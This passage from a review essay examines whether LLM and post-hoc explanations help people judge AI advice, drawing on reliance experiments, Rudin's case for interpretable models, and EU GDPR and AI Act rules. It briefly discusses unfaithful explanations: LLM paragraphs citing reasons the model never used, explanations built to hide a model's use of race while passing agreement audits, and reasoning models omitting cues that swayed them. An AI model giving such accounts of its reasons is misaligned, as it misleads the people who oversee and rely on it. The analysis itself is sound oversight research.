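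Newer models give readers no dependable advantage either. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory with an LLM told to argue for or against it, in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. The LLMs could substantially raise or lower belief, and the truth had no consistent advantage. People who heard the case for the theory rated the LLM as more informative. However, arguing against a theory produced more of the large changes in belief, and a later correction could reverse the effect of arguing for it. Readers are therefore more likely to reject a one-sided argument after a correction than on their own, which is a reason to show them the other side.

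### Arguments for and against an exam answer

Palod and colleagues tested this with questions from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. Each person judged eight answers, half of them right, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. Everyone, including readers of two-sided text, saw the AI's answer, so the comparison between one-sided and two-sided text is cleaner than in Si and colleagues' study.

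The acceptance rates and misplaced trust below come from Palod and colleagues. Misplaced trust is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Discrimination (d′) and response bias (c) are calculated from the acceptance rates.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Misplaced trust | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
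| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

Readers of two-sided text accepted wrong answers least often. They were about as ready to accept answers as people who saw only the answer, so general caution does not explain the difference. This result is more encouraging than that of the fact-checking experiment.

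But the reasoning trace helped people tell right answers from wrong ones as much as two-sided text did, and the other two formats also scored above the bare answer on this measure. The abstract therefore goes too far in claiming that only two-sided text improved this ability. The summary also made people both accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones, an effect that Palod and colleagues attribute only to two-sided text.

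The paper also wrongly describes two-sided text as the only format that reduced misplaced trust below the level for the bare answer, when all four formats did. Palod and colleagues attribute the high level for the bare answer to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects. That can't explain the difference between groups, because they recruited every group the same way and assigned people at random.

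The significance tests appear only in an appendix, which compares each format with two-sided text. People shown two-sided text judged more answers correctly than people shown only the bare answer (p = 0.032), and the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.73 times as high with one-sided text as with two-sided text (p = 0.017). Two-sided text and the reasoning trace did not differ significantly on accuracy or on acceptance of wrong answers. The appendix doesn't compare the trace with the bare answer, but the trace would probably have shown a similar advantage in accuracy, since it led to almost the same accuracy as two-sided text.

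None of this is strong evidence. The appendix reports 15 comparisons without mentioning a correction for multiple comparisons, and one result near p = 0.03 could easily arise by chance. In a simpler calculation there, two-sided text has an accuracy advantage of 7.3 percentage points over the bare answer (95% confidence interval −2.6 to 17.0). With 25 people per group, a difference in d′ would have to be roughly 0.5 to be unlikely by chance, and the largest in the table is about 0.4. The experiment gives some reason to prefer two-sided text to one-sided text, but it can't rank all five formats.

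### What is in the opposing argument?

In one problem, the AI correctly evaluates an integral as π²/4 − 2. The text arguing against this answer lists mistakes that someone might make, such as treating an even function as odd, or computing one step as −1 instead of 1, which would give π²/4 + 2. The AI had made none of these mistakes.

A reader who can follow the mathematics may notice that the objections are all hypothetical and take this as a sign that the answer is sound. Other readers learn only that something could have gone wrong, which is true of every answer. Two-sided text can help them only if the objections to wrong answers look stronger than the objections to right ones.

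Opposing arguments may also reduce accuracy among people who don't need help. Among participants who said they knew the solution immediately, 80.0% of judgments were correct with the answer alone and 61.5% with two-sided text. Among those who thought they might solve the problem with more time, 47.4% were correct with the answer alone and 64.0% with two-sided text. These subgroups are small, but a bank or hospital should test two-sided text on its own specialists before assuming it will help them.

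The trace may instead have worked because confusion warned readers to doubt the answer. Polished text may remove that warning. When readers reported that a trace had not helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, they accepted only 35.6% of answers, and 66.7% of their judgments were correct. When they found the trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of answers, and 55.8% of their judgments were correct. However, people rated the trace after judging the answer, so some may have called it unhelpful because they had already rejected the answer.

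### How much does the extra caution cost?

In both experiments, readers shown two-sided instead of one-sided text accepted fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones. Whether this improves their overall accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. In Si and colleagues' study, adding the second argument lowered readers' accuracy by 14 percentage points when ChatGPT was right and raised it by 21 when ChatGPT was wrong, so it would raise overall accuracy only if the AI were right less than 60% of the time. The figures from Palod and colleagues give a threshold of about 64%.

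Most organisations would use a more accurate system than that. If the AI were right 90% of the time and people responded as they did in these experiments, two-sided text would be worthwhile only if following a wrong answer did about five or six times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That could be true of choosing a drug dose, but probably not of sorting customer reviews. The second argument also takes time to read.

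### Answering before seeing the AI

Another approach changes when people see the advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested "cognitive forcing", which makes people stop and think, for example by having them commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. According to the summary of research in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), this method reduces overreliance and can improve the joint performance of people and AI, even when explanations are available.

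Better joint performance suggests that people did more than distrust all the advice, but it doesn't by itself show that they got better at telling right advice from wrong. The benefit also seems to vary, since the order made no significant difference to final accuracy in Xu and colleagues' skin experiments. And the method saves much less time than AI could, because people have to do the whole task themselves.

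People who commit to an answer may also stick to it. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced players in trivia tournaments. Each team agreed on an answer, then saw answers from two AI systems with confidence scores and explanations, and could change its answer. Teams failed to adopt a correct AI answer in 3.9% of cases and abandoned their own correct answer for a wrong one in 1.7%. They were especially likely to miss a correct AI answer when the other AI agreed with their mistake, failing to adopt it 64.5% of the time.

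Every team answered first, so the tournament can't show how answering first affected the results. After that, confidence scores and explanations gave the teams limited help. When a team and an AI disagreed, the AI's confidence was almost no use for deciding which was right. For example, one team had to name the element midway between boron and fluorine. One AI was 93% confident in carbon, and the other was 87% confident in the correct answer, nitrogen.

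Explanations that cited specific clues from the question made teams 12% more likely to give up a wrong answer. But teams tended to trust explanations for superficial features, such as containing quotations, even though coherent reasoning was a better sign that the AI was right. Adding citations could therefore also make wrong answers more persuasive, unless readers check whether the citations support the conclusion.

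### Warnings and stated limits

A general warning that an AI can make mistakes is the same for every answer, so it contains no information about which answers to reject. It can help people tell right answers from wrong ones only if it leads them to check more carefully. Palod and colleagues report that several interventions for LLM advice tested in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) reduced overreliance but did not improve appropriate reliance. This suggests that people became more reluctant to follow advice without getting better at choosing which advice to follow.

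Ventura and colleagues tried a more specific warning. They asked 418 people in the United Kingdom to assess 15 AI predictions about skin lesions. Each prediction came with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a heat map, but no written explanation. Before they began, one group saw that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of the same lesion could greatly change the AI's prediction. Four other groups got different introductions without this demonstration.

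Of the five introductions, only the one with the demonstration reliably affected how closely people's trust matched the AI's performance, and only when people rated individual predictions. Which 15 cases a person happened to see made a much larger difference. Participants also struggled to separate their trust in a prediction from their estimate of its accuracy.

The study measured trust ratings, not whether people followed the AI, so it can't show whether the warning helped them reject wrong predictions. A warning can bring trust ratings closer to a system's accuracy simply by lowering all of them.

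In that study, people's calibration did not steadily improve over the 15 cases, but in Gor and colleagues' tournaments, the error rate fell from 28% to 18% over the rounds. One likely reason is that the trivia players found out how well their AI partners were doing, while participants in the skin study weren't told which predictions were correct. A bank could give its officers similar feedback only on the loans it granted.

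### Evidence in the same window

Readers can check an answer more directly if they see the evidence for it. In the trivia experiment by Kim and colleagues, sources helped people tell correct answers from incorrect ones, but most people never opened a link. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) made checking easier by putting two evidence documents in the same window as the AI's verdict. Of the 208 participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. This fits the cost-benefit account that Vasconcelos and colleagues tested with mazes.

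Each participant judged eight claims from fact-checking websites, with help from a model that was right on half of them. They could use the model's verdict or choose to do more research. All three groups saw the evidence. One group also saw a sentence restating the verdict and the model's certainty, a second read reasons for the verdict, and a third read reasons for the model's level of certainty, such as a conflict between two documents.

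| Text shown with the evidence | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | d′ | Opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restated verdict and certainty | 72.8% | 35.5% | 0.98 | 83% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 0.98 | 57% |
| Reasons for the certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 1.03 | 55% |

All three groups used right verdicts about twice as often as wrong ones. Explaining the model's uncertainty didn't help readers tell the two apart (d′ was nearly identical across groups), and the type of text made no significant difference to how often they used the verdict. Some readers found the uncertainty explanations confusing. One explanation described the same document as raising the model's certainty in one sentence and lowering it in the next.

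Readers who had written reasons were much less likely to open all the evidence, yet they judged the verdicts about as well as people who had opened more of it. This benefits busy readers, but it could become a risk if the explanation misreports a document that nobody opens. The researchers had edited some of the explanations to meet the study's aims, so unedited LLM text might be less dependable.

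Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence let people evaluate the AI successfully. This is plausible, but every group had the evidence, so the experiment can't show how much it helped. People could also choose more research without penalty, which may have made them more cautious than they would be at work. Still, the result is a counterexample to the idea that written explanations always increase overreliance.

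The model's certainty score did influence people, who used 62.6% of its high-certainty verdicts and 46.5% of its low-certainty ones. The researchers had arranged the claims so that certainty was unrelated to correctness, so following the score could not help them. If a model is more certain when it is more likely to be right, following its score would help people tell correct verdicts from incorrect ones. Showing probabilities seemed to do this on Cohen and colleagues' visual puzzles but not on their logic questions.

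Readers can also trust evidence more than they should. Warren and colleagues left out the names of the sources, and many participants tried to guess which ones were reliable from the writing style or the presence of statistics. In an early version of the study, participants were asked only to judge whether a claim was true. They concentrated on the documents and largely ignored the AI, which raised the question of whether its verdict was needed. The researchers changed the task partly to make people pay attention to the AI.

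In the loan example, showing the relevant line of the file next to each sentence of the explanation would let the officer see at once that the house was invented. Arguments for and against the applicant repaying the loan can remind her of facts she has overlooked, but she has nothing to check their conclusions against.

Si and colleagues suggest showing readers an explanation when the AI is likely to be right and the original passages when it is likely to be wrong. This would save reading time on easy cases and avoid showing persuasive text on doubtful ones. The approach depends on a reliable estimate of when the AI is wrong. A bank with such an estimate could also use it without any written explanation, by sending doubtful applications to an officer who decides them from the file.

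## Is explaining opaque systems the wrong aim?

Two-sided text, warnings and on-screen evidence are all meant to help readers cope with a system that remains a black box. Some researchers think a bank or hospital should instead use a model that people can follow, or else test its black box thoroughly. In their view, explaining the black box afterwards mostly makes it look more trustworthy than it is.

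*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) is the best-known argument that explaining opaque systems is the wrong aim. Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation can't match the black box completely, so it must be wrong somewhere. She also argues that for many important decisions, an interpretable model (one simple enough for people to follow) is just as accurate. She concludes that organisations should use that model, which needs no separate explanation.

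### Must a post-hoc explanation be wrong?

Rudin means explanations that are small models, such as the weighted sum of words that LIME fits to a black box's predictions. If such a copy were completely faithful, it would be the same as the original, and the bank wouldn't need the original. A copy that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong about the other 10%, and a reader who doesn't know which cases those are can't fully trust any of it.

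A simple model that copies an opaque one can misrepresent how it works even when their predictions match. Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history but not race. Because both facts are correlated with race, a copy could make fairly accurate predictions from race instead. An explanation based on that copy would wrongly attribute a black defendant's prediction to his race, which the original model did not use. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, a secret scoring system that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. ProPublica fitted a simple model that included race to the COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. Rudin would rather call such copies "summaries of predictions" than explanations.

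An explanation of one loan refusal doesn't have to describe every other refusal, which weakens the objection that such explanations are wrong somewhere. "With a job, this applicant would have got the loan" covers one person and one change, and the bank can confirm it by running the system again with that change. The statement can still be true even though it leaves out nearly everything about the model.

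Rudin objects to incomplete explanations too. In one of her examples, the heat maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" highlight almost the same parts of a photograph of a dog, so neither shows how the network used those parts. *Re-focusing explainability in medicine* (2022) argues instead that an explanation only has to be sufficient for doctors and patients to understand what the output means for care, and that how much is sufficient depends on the situation.

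Part of Rudin's argument does not apply to LLM explanations. A paragraph about one applicant contains no predictions about others, so we can't measure how often it agrees with the model, and even a perfect paragraph could not replace the model. But her worry about reasons the model never used applies more strongly, because LIME has to run the black box many times to get its weights, while an LLM can write a paragraph of reasons without running it at all.

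### Three rules instead of 130 factors

Rudin's case for interpretable models is strongest for tabular data with meaningful columns, like a loan file. Once analysts have prepared such data, she argues, simple models usually do about as well as complex ones. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on the same data. Understanding the models helped more than the choice of algorithm, because it let the team find and correct mistakes in the data.

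Her main example is COMPAS, which needs more than 130 facts about each person. A program called CORELS searched data from Broward County, Florida, for a short list of rules that would do the same job. The list it found predicts an arrest within two years if the person is

- male and aged 18 to 20, or
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or
- of any age with more than three prior offences.

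For everyone else it predicts no arrest. On the Broward County data, these rules and COMPAS had similar rates of both kinds of error. CORELS chooses the list that minimises

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

The analyst sets λ, the penalty for each extra rule. If λ is 0.01, a fourth rule has to reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point to be worth adding. Checking every possible list could take impractically long, but CORELS can eliminate most of them without checking them, and it finished this search in under a minute.

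A judge can apply the three rules in seconds and see what they leave out, such as the seriousness of the current charge. According to Rudin, COMPAS also leaves this out, and many judges may not know that. Short rules also require fewer entries, which reduces the chance of typing errors. If a clerk mistypes 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

A bank could similarly replace its credit model with a scorecard of a few lines. An LLM could still write the letter to the applicant, and anyone could check the letter against the scorecard. But this solves only the problem of faithfulness. The scorecard couldn't distinguish between Fok and Weld's two applicants with identical files. Fok and Weld also found no significant benefit to people's decisions from replacing post-hoc explanations with interpretable models.

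The usual reply to Rudin is that many tasks have no interpretable substitute for a black box. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) notes that many AI medical devices cleared by American regulators are black boxes, and suggests this may be because people think black boxes do better on data with huge numbers of variables, such as images and genetic data. Rudin answers that designers can build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy, and that she has never come across a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box.

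She wrote that in 2018, before LLM chatbots. Her remedy does not carry over to systems in which an LLM makes the decision, because a short list of rules can't be used to interpret an applicant's letter or answer a doctor's question in ordinary language. It may still work for part of such a system. An LLM could extract facts from the letter, quoting the line each came from, and the decision could then be calculated with a scorecard. The officer could check each fact against its line, but anything in the letter that didn't fit the scorecard would be lost.

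Rudin recognises why companies prefer black boxes. Interpretable models take more time and expertise to build, and a firm that charges for each prediction would struggle to sell three rules that anyone can copy. She therefore proposes a legal ban on black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions where an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A milder version would require companies to report how accurate the interpretable alternative is.

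### Trust in a model that people would reject

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested how far misleading explanations can hide a model's faults. They asked 47 law students which facts a model should and shouldn't use to predict whether a defendant on bail would flee or commit another crime. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to consider past imprisonment and missed court dates. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the other two.

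Forty-one of the students each saw either the model's actual rules or one of three explanations of it. All were asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Would trust the model |
|---|---|
| The model's actual rules | 9.1% |
| Explanation that mentions race, gender, past imprisonment and missed court dates | 10% |
| Explanation that mentions none of the four | 70% |
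| Explanation that mentions past imprisonment and missed court dates, but not race or gender | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between the top and bottom halves of the table is unlikely to be due to chance. The students' written reasons also showed that they were looking mainly for race and gender. Telling them beforehand that the explanations described correlations, not causes, did not prevent the effect.

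All three explanations matched the model's predictions in more than 97% of test cases. This was possible because other facts, such as postcode, can stand in for race. An auditor who measured only agreement would have approved all three.

The result partly supports Rudin, because students who saw the model's actual rules rejected it. But students who read a post-hoc explanation that mentioned race and gender rejected it just as often. Disclosing that the model used race and gender mattered more than whether students saw the model itself or a description of it.

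The experiment used lists of rules rather than prose, and asked about deploying a whole model rather than accepting one decision. A company could get a similar effect from an LLM by telling it not to mention race. The LLM might also omit race without being told to, just as reasoning models often omit cues that influenced them.

Letting people ask questions seemed to help. Six more students could explore the model with an interactive tool, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted the model. The tool computed each answer from the model's predictions. A chatbot that makes up its answers would not give the same protection, and in He and colleagues' loan experiment, an LLM agent made overreliance worse.

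### Misleading people by accident

Explanations can mislead people even when their designers act in good faith. Ehsan and Riedl (2021), in *Explainability Pitfalls*, distinguish such cases from dark patterns, which are designs meant to trick people. They found an example in their own research, in which people watched videos of three robots crossing a field of rolling boulders and lava to fetch food for stranded explorers. The robots behaved identically, but one gave reasons in plain language, one spoke without giving reasons, and one displayed only numbers.

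The numbers were the robot's estimates of how good each possible action was. Viewers did not know this, or which number belonged to which action. Even so, both those with a background in AI and those without put unwarranted faith in them. Viewers with an AI background found this robot the hardest to understand but thought it more intelligent, and many expected to be able to use the numbers later. Viewers without that background took the numbers as a sign of intelligence because they couldn't understand them.

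LLM prose can't benefit from being incomprehensible, as the robot's numbers did. But readers also give prose credit for its form. For example, longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. The robot study also complicates Rudin's remedy, because the numbers were true values from inside the system and still misled people about how intelligent the robot was. However, viewers only gave their impressions and never had to decide whether to follow a robot's advice.

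Ehsan and Riedl suggest that designers should encourage users to reflect instead of aiming for acceptance, for example by asking them what would have happened if one fact had been different. They don't think designers can foresee every such effect, so they also recommend studying how different kinds of users react.

### Is thorough testing enough?

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, propose a different remedy from Rudin's. They argue that, for decisions about individual patients, current methods of explaining medical AI are unlikely to deliver any of the benefits advocates hope for: trust from staff, transparent decisions and less bias. They would rely instead on thorough validation, which means testing the system on many patients whose diagnoses are known. Babic and colleagues also warn against requiring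 explanations of medical black boxes. They say such explanations give people "ersatz understanding", in a passage quoted in HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*.

In 2021, the methods in question were mostly heat maps and feature attributions, but the objection also applies to LLM text. A doctor who reads a good argument for a diagnosis still doesn't know whether this patient has the disease, because an LLM could have argued equally well for a different diagnosis. Some of the radiologists who read GPT-4's reasoning did become more accurate, so the text can be useful even if it doesn't show that the diagnosis is correct.

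Validation doesn't offer it either, because an overall accuracy rate doesn't identify the patients whose diagnoses are wrong. Validation can also miss faults that haven't yet caused errors. CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI* describes a classifier that correctly reported a brain tumour on a scan. A tool that highlights the part of an image responsible for a prediction showed that the classifier had relied on the patient's eyeball. An accuracy test would have counted this case as a success. Because this fault is common in models for brain scans, developers now often remove eyes and skulls from the images before training.

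Rudin describes a similar case in which a neural network for chest X-rays had learned to use the word "portable", which was printed on images from one type of machine. She writes that an interpretable model "or even an explainable model" would have exposed this, conceding that post-hoc explanations can be good for finding faults.

The experiments on reliance test whether a reader handles one piece of advice better, so they don't measure this benefit to a developer, who looks at many cases and can repair the model. She can also test her suspicion, for example by covering the word "portable" and running the network again, so an explanation that is only sometimes faithful can still save her time. A doctor deciding about one patient has less use for an explanation that might be false. So a hospital could reasonably use explanations when it chooses and maintains a system, but not show them to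 doctors.

Explanations can also teach people to do a task themselves, though wrong explanations teach the wrong lessons, as they did with architectural styles. A person affected by a decision may also need an explanation to challenge it. In *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, Ploug and Holm (2025) argue that current concepts of explainability fail to serve patients' interests. European law is now more specific about what an explanation must contain for people refused credit.

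### A refusal over ten euros a month

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found that she couldn't afford it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Dun & Bradstreet told her it had weighted certain facts about her equally, and disclosed a score that showed very good credit. An Austrian court saw clear signs that this information was untrue, since the actual assessment had led the phone company to refuse her. The court asked the EU's highest court what information Dun & Bradstreet had to give her.

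*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in case C-203/22, holds that she has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The company must give it concisely and intelligibly. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because most people couldn't use them. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result could be enough. The company must also explain the difference between the good score it disclosed and the assessment that led to the refusal.

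The judgment partly settles Rudin's question about whether the GDPR requires an explanation to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. Even a clear account is inadequate if it describes a procedure the company did not apply. Completeness is a different matter, since the Court wants a short explanation. The Court did not require companies to use interpretable models, but said that a system's complexity does not excuse them from explaining it.

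The Court's suggestion about different data suits black boxes well, because a bank can rerun its system with one fact changed. That answer would be right even where SHAP scores mislead, as they did for the unemployed and overdrawn applicant. Rudin doubts that this kind of explanation is sufficient, partly because the smallest change that would reverse a refusal differs from person to person, and the model can't determine which changes are easy for whom.

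The judgment gives customers limited means of checking what they are told. An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose its formula, the customer's values and a year's worth of scores from the same calculation, so that she could verify the explanation herself. The Court of Justice of the European Union did not require this disclosure for an explanation to be meaningful. If a company claims that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

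The Austrian customer had reason to be suspicious because she was refused despite a very good score. An LLM given the refusal could easily have written a paragraph attributing it to her income or address, whether or not either had affected the decision. Such a paragraph would break the same rule, but she would have had less reason to complain.

### What the AI Act asks for

The GDPR right covers decisions that a machine makes alone. The Court ruled in 2023 that a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it, according to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. The right may therefore cover a bank's refusals if its officers nearly always follow the system, even though a person signs each one.

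The EU's AI Act goes further when people make the decision with AI help. Under Article 86, someone significantly affected by a decision can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and of the main elements of the decision. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, this right covers most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, including credit scoring, but applies only where no other EU law already gives the same right. A commentary from AlgoSoc questions how much the article adds to the GDPR but concludes it can still be useful. The European consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), wants the explanations to be good enough for people to challenge decisions effectively.

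Article 14 protects people indirectly, through the staff who oversee the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must supply a high-risk system in a form that lets those staff interpret its output correctly, override it, and "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on it, which the Act calls automation bias. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that this oversight is aimed particularly at risks that persist even when a system meets the Act's other requirements, such as accuracy and transparency.

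An unfaithful paragraph would probably fail Article 86, because reasons that played no part in a decision are not main elements of that decision. But the article doesn't mention faithfulness, and no court has yet decided the point, as the Court of Justice did for the GDPR. The question is more complicated when an officer makes the final decision. If a false paragraph about savings convinces her to refuse a loan, savings really are a main element of her decision, and a truthful letter would have to explain where she got the idea.

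Article 14 is easier to satisfy without achieving its purpose. A paragraph that misreports the system's reasons works against that purpose by making it harder for the officer to interpret the output correctly. The article requires that she be able to remain aware of automation bias and override the system, but it sets no limit on how often she accepts wrong advice. A bank could add a warning and an override button and claim to have complied, even if the explanatory text made officers accept more mistakes. An experiment with and without the text would be better evidence, but the article does not require one.

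Not all of these duties are in force. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the rules on listed high-risk uses, including Article 14. The amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* does not postpone Article 86, which formally applied from 2 August 2026. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them don't apply until December 2027, so probably no one can use it before then. Systems already on the market by December 2027 are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly. The GDPR right applies now, although White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that separate changes to the GDPR were still under negotiation when the amended Act took effect.

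### Do officers want to know?

A right to an explanation helps a refused applicant, who has every reason to read it, but the loan officer may prefer not to. *Explanations on Mute*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, describes an experiment in which Alex Chan, an economist at the school, tested this. Participants acted as loan officers and allocated a real, interest-free loan of $10,000 between two unemployed borrowers. An AI had rated one borrower low risk and the other high risk. Participants could choose whether to see these ratings and, in many conditions, whether to see an explanation of them.

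About 80% of participants chose to see the ratings, but only about 45% chose to see the explanation. Participants who earned a larger bonus if the loan was repaid were more likely than others to look at the rating and more likely to avoid the explanation, especially when they knew that it might involve race and gender. In a condition that drew attention to fairness, they skipped the explanation about 10 percentage points more often than people whose pay didn't depend on repayment. The gap almost disappeared when arbitrary details replaced the demographic information. Chan concludes that people avoided the explanation because it might make them face the fact that the more profitable choice could be discriminatory.

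This weakens the case for explanations as a safeguard against bias, because the people with the most to gain from a biased model were the least willing to look at them. It also limits what employers can learn from the experiments on reliance. Most of them show everyone the explanation, so they measure the effect of reading it but not what happens when busy or reluctant staff can skip it.

Chan's second experiment shows how an explanation could improve a single decision. An AI had labelled a loan high risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in the borrower's employment. Participants said how much they would pay to learn whether the gap was the reason. They then learned for free that the borrower had spent those two years studying full time for a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because participants now knew to discount the label if the gap had caused it,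 but still take it as a warning if something else had.

Participants instead offered 25.6% less for the explanation than before. Their offers rose, by 23.7%, only when the researcher guided them through the logic. The Harvard Business School AI Institute presents this as a new kind of bias, in which people fail to see that an explanation would help them combine their own knowledge with the AI's predictions.

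The officer often has such knowledge, such as a signed contract for a new job that isn't in the file. To use it, she needs to know what the system actually counted against the applicant. If an LLM's explanation wrongly cites the employment gap, she will dismiss a warning that was really about his debts. Fok and Weld are right that faithfulness hardly matters when she can check the system's answer directly, but she can't do that with a loan, so a false reason could lead her to overrule a sound refusal.
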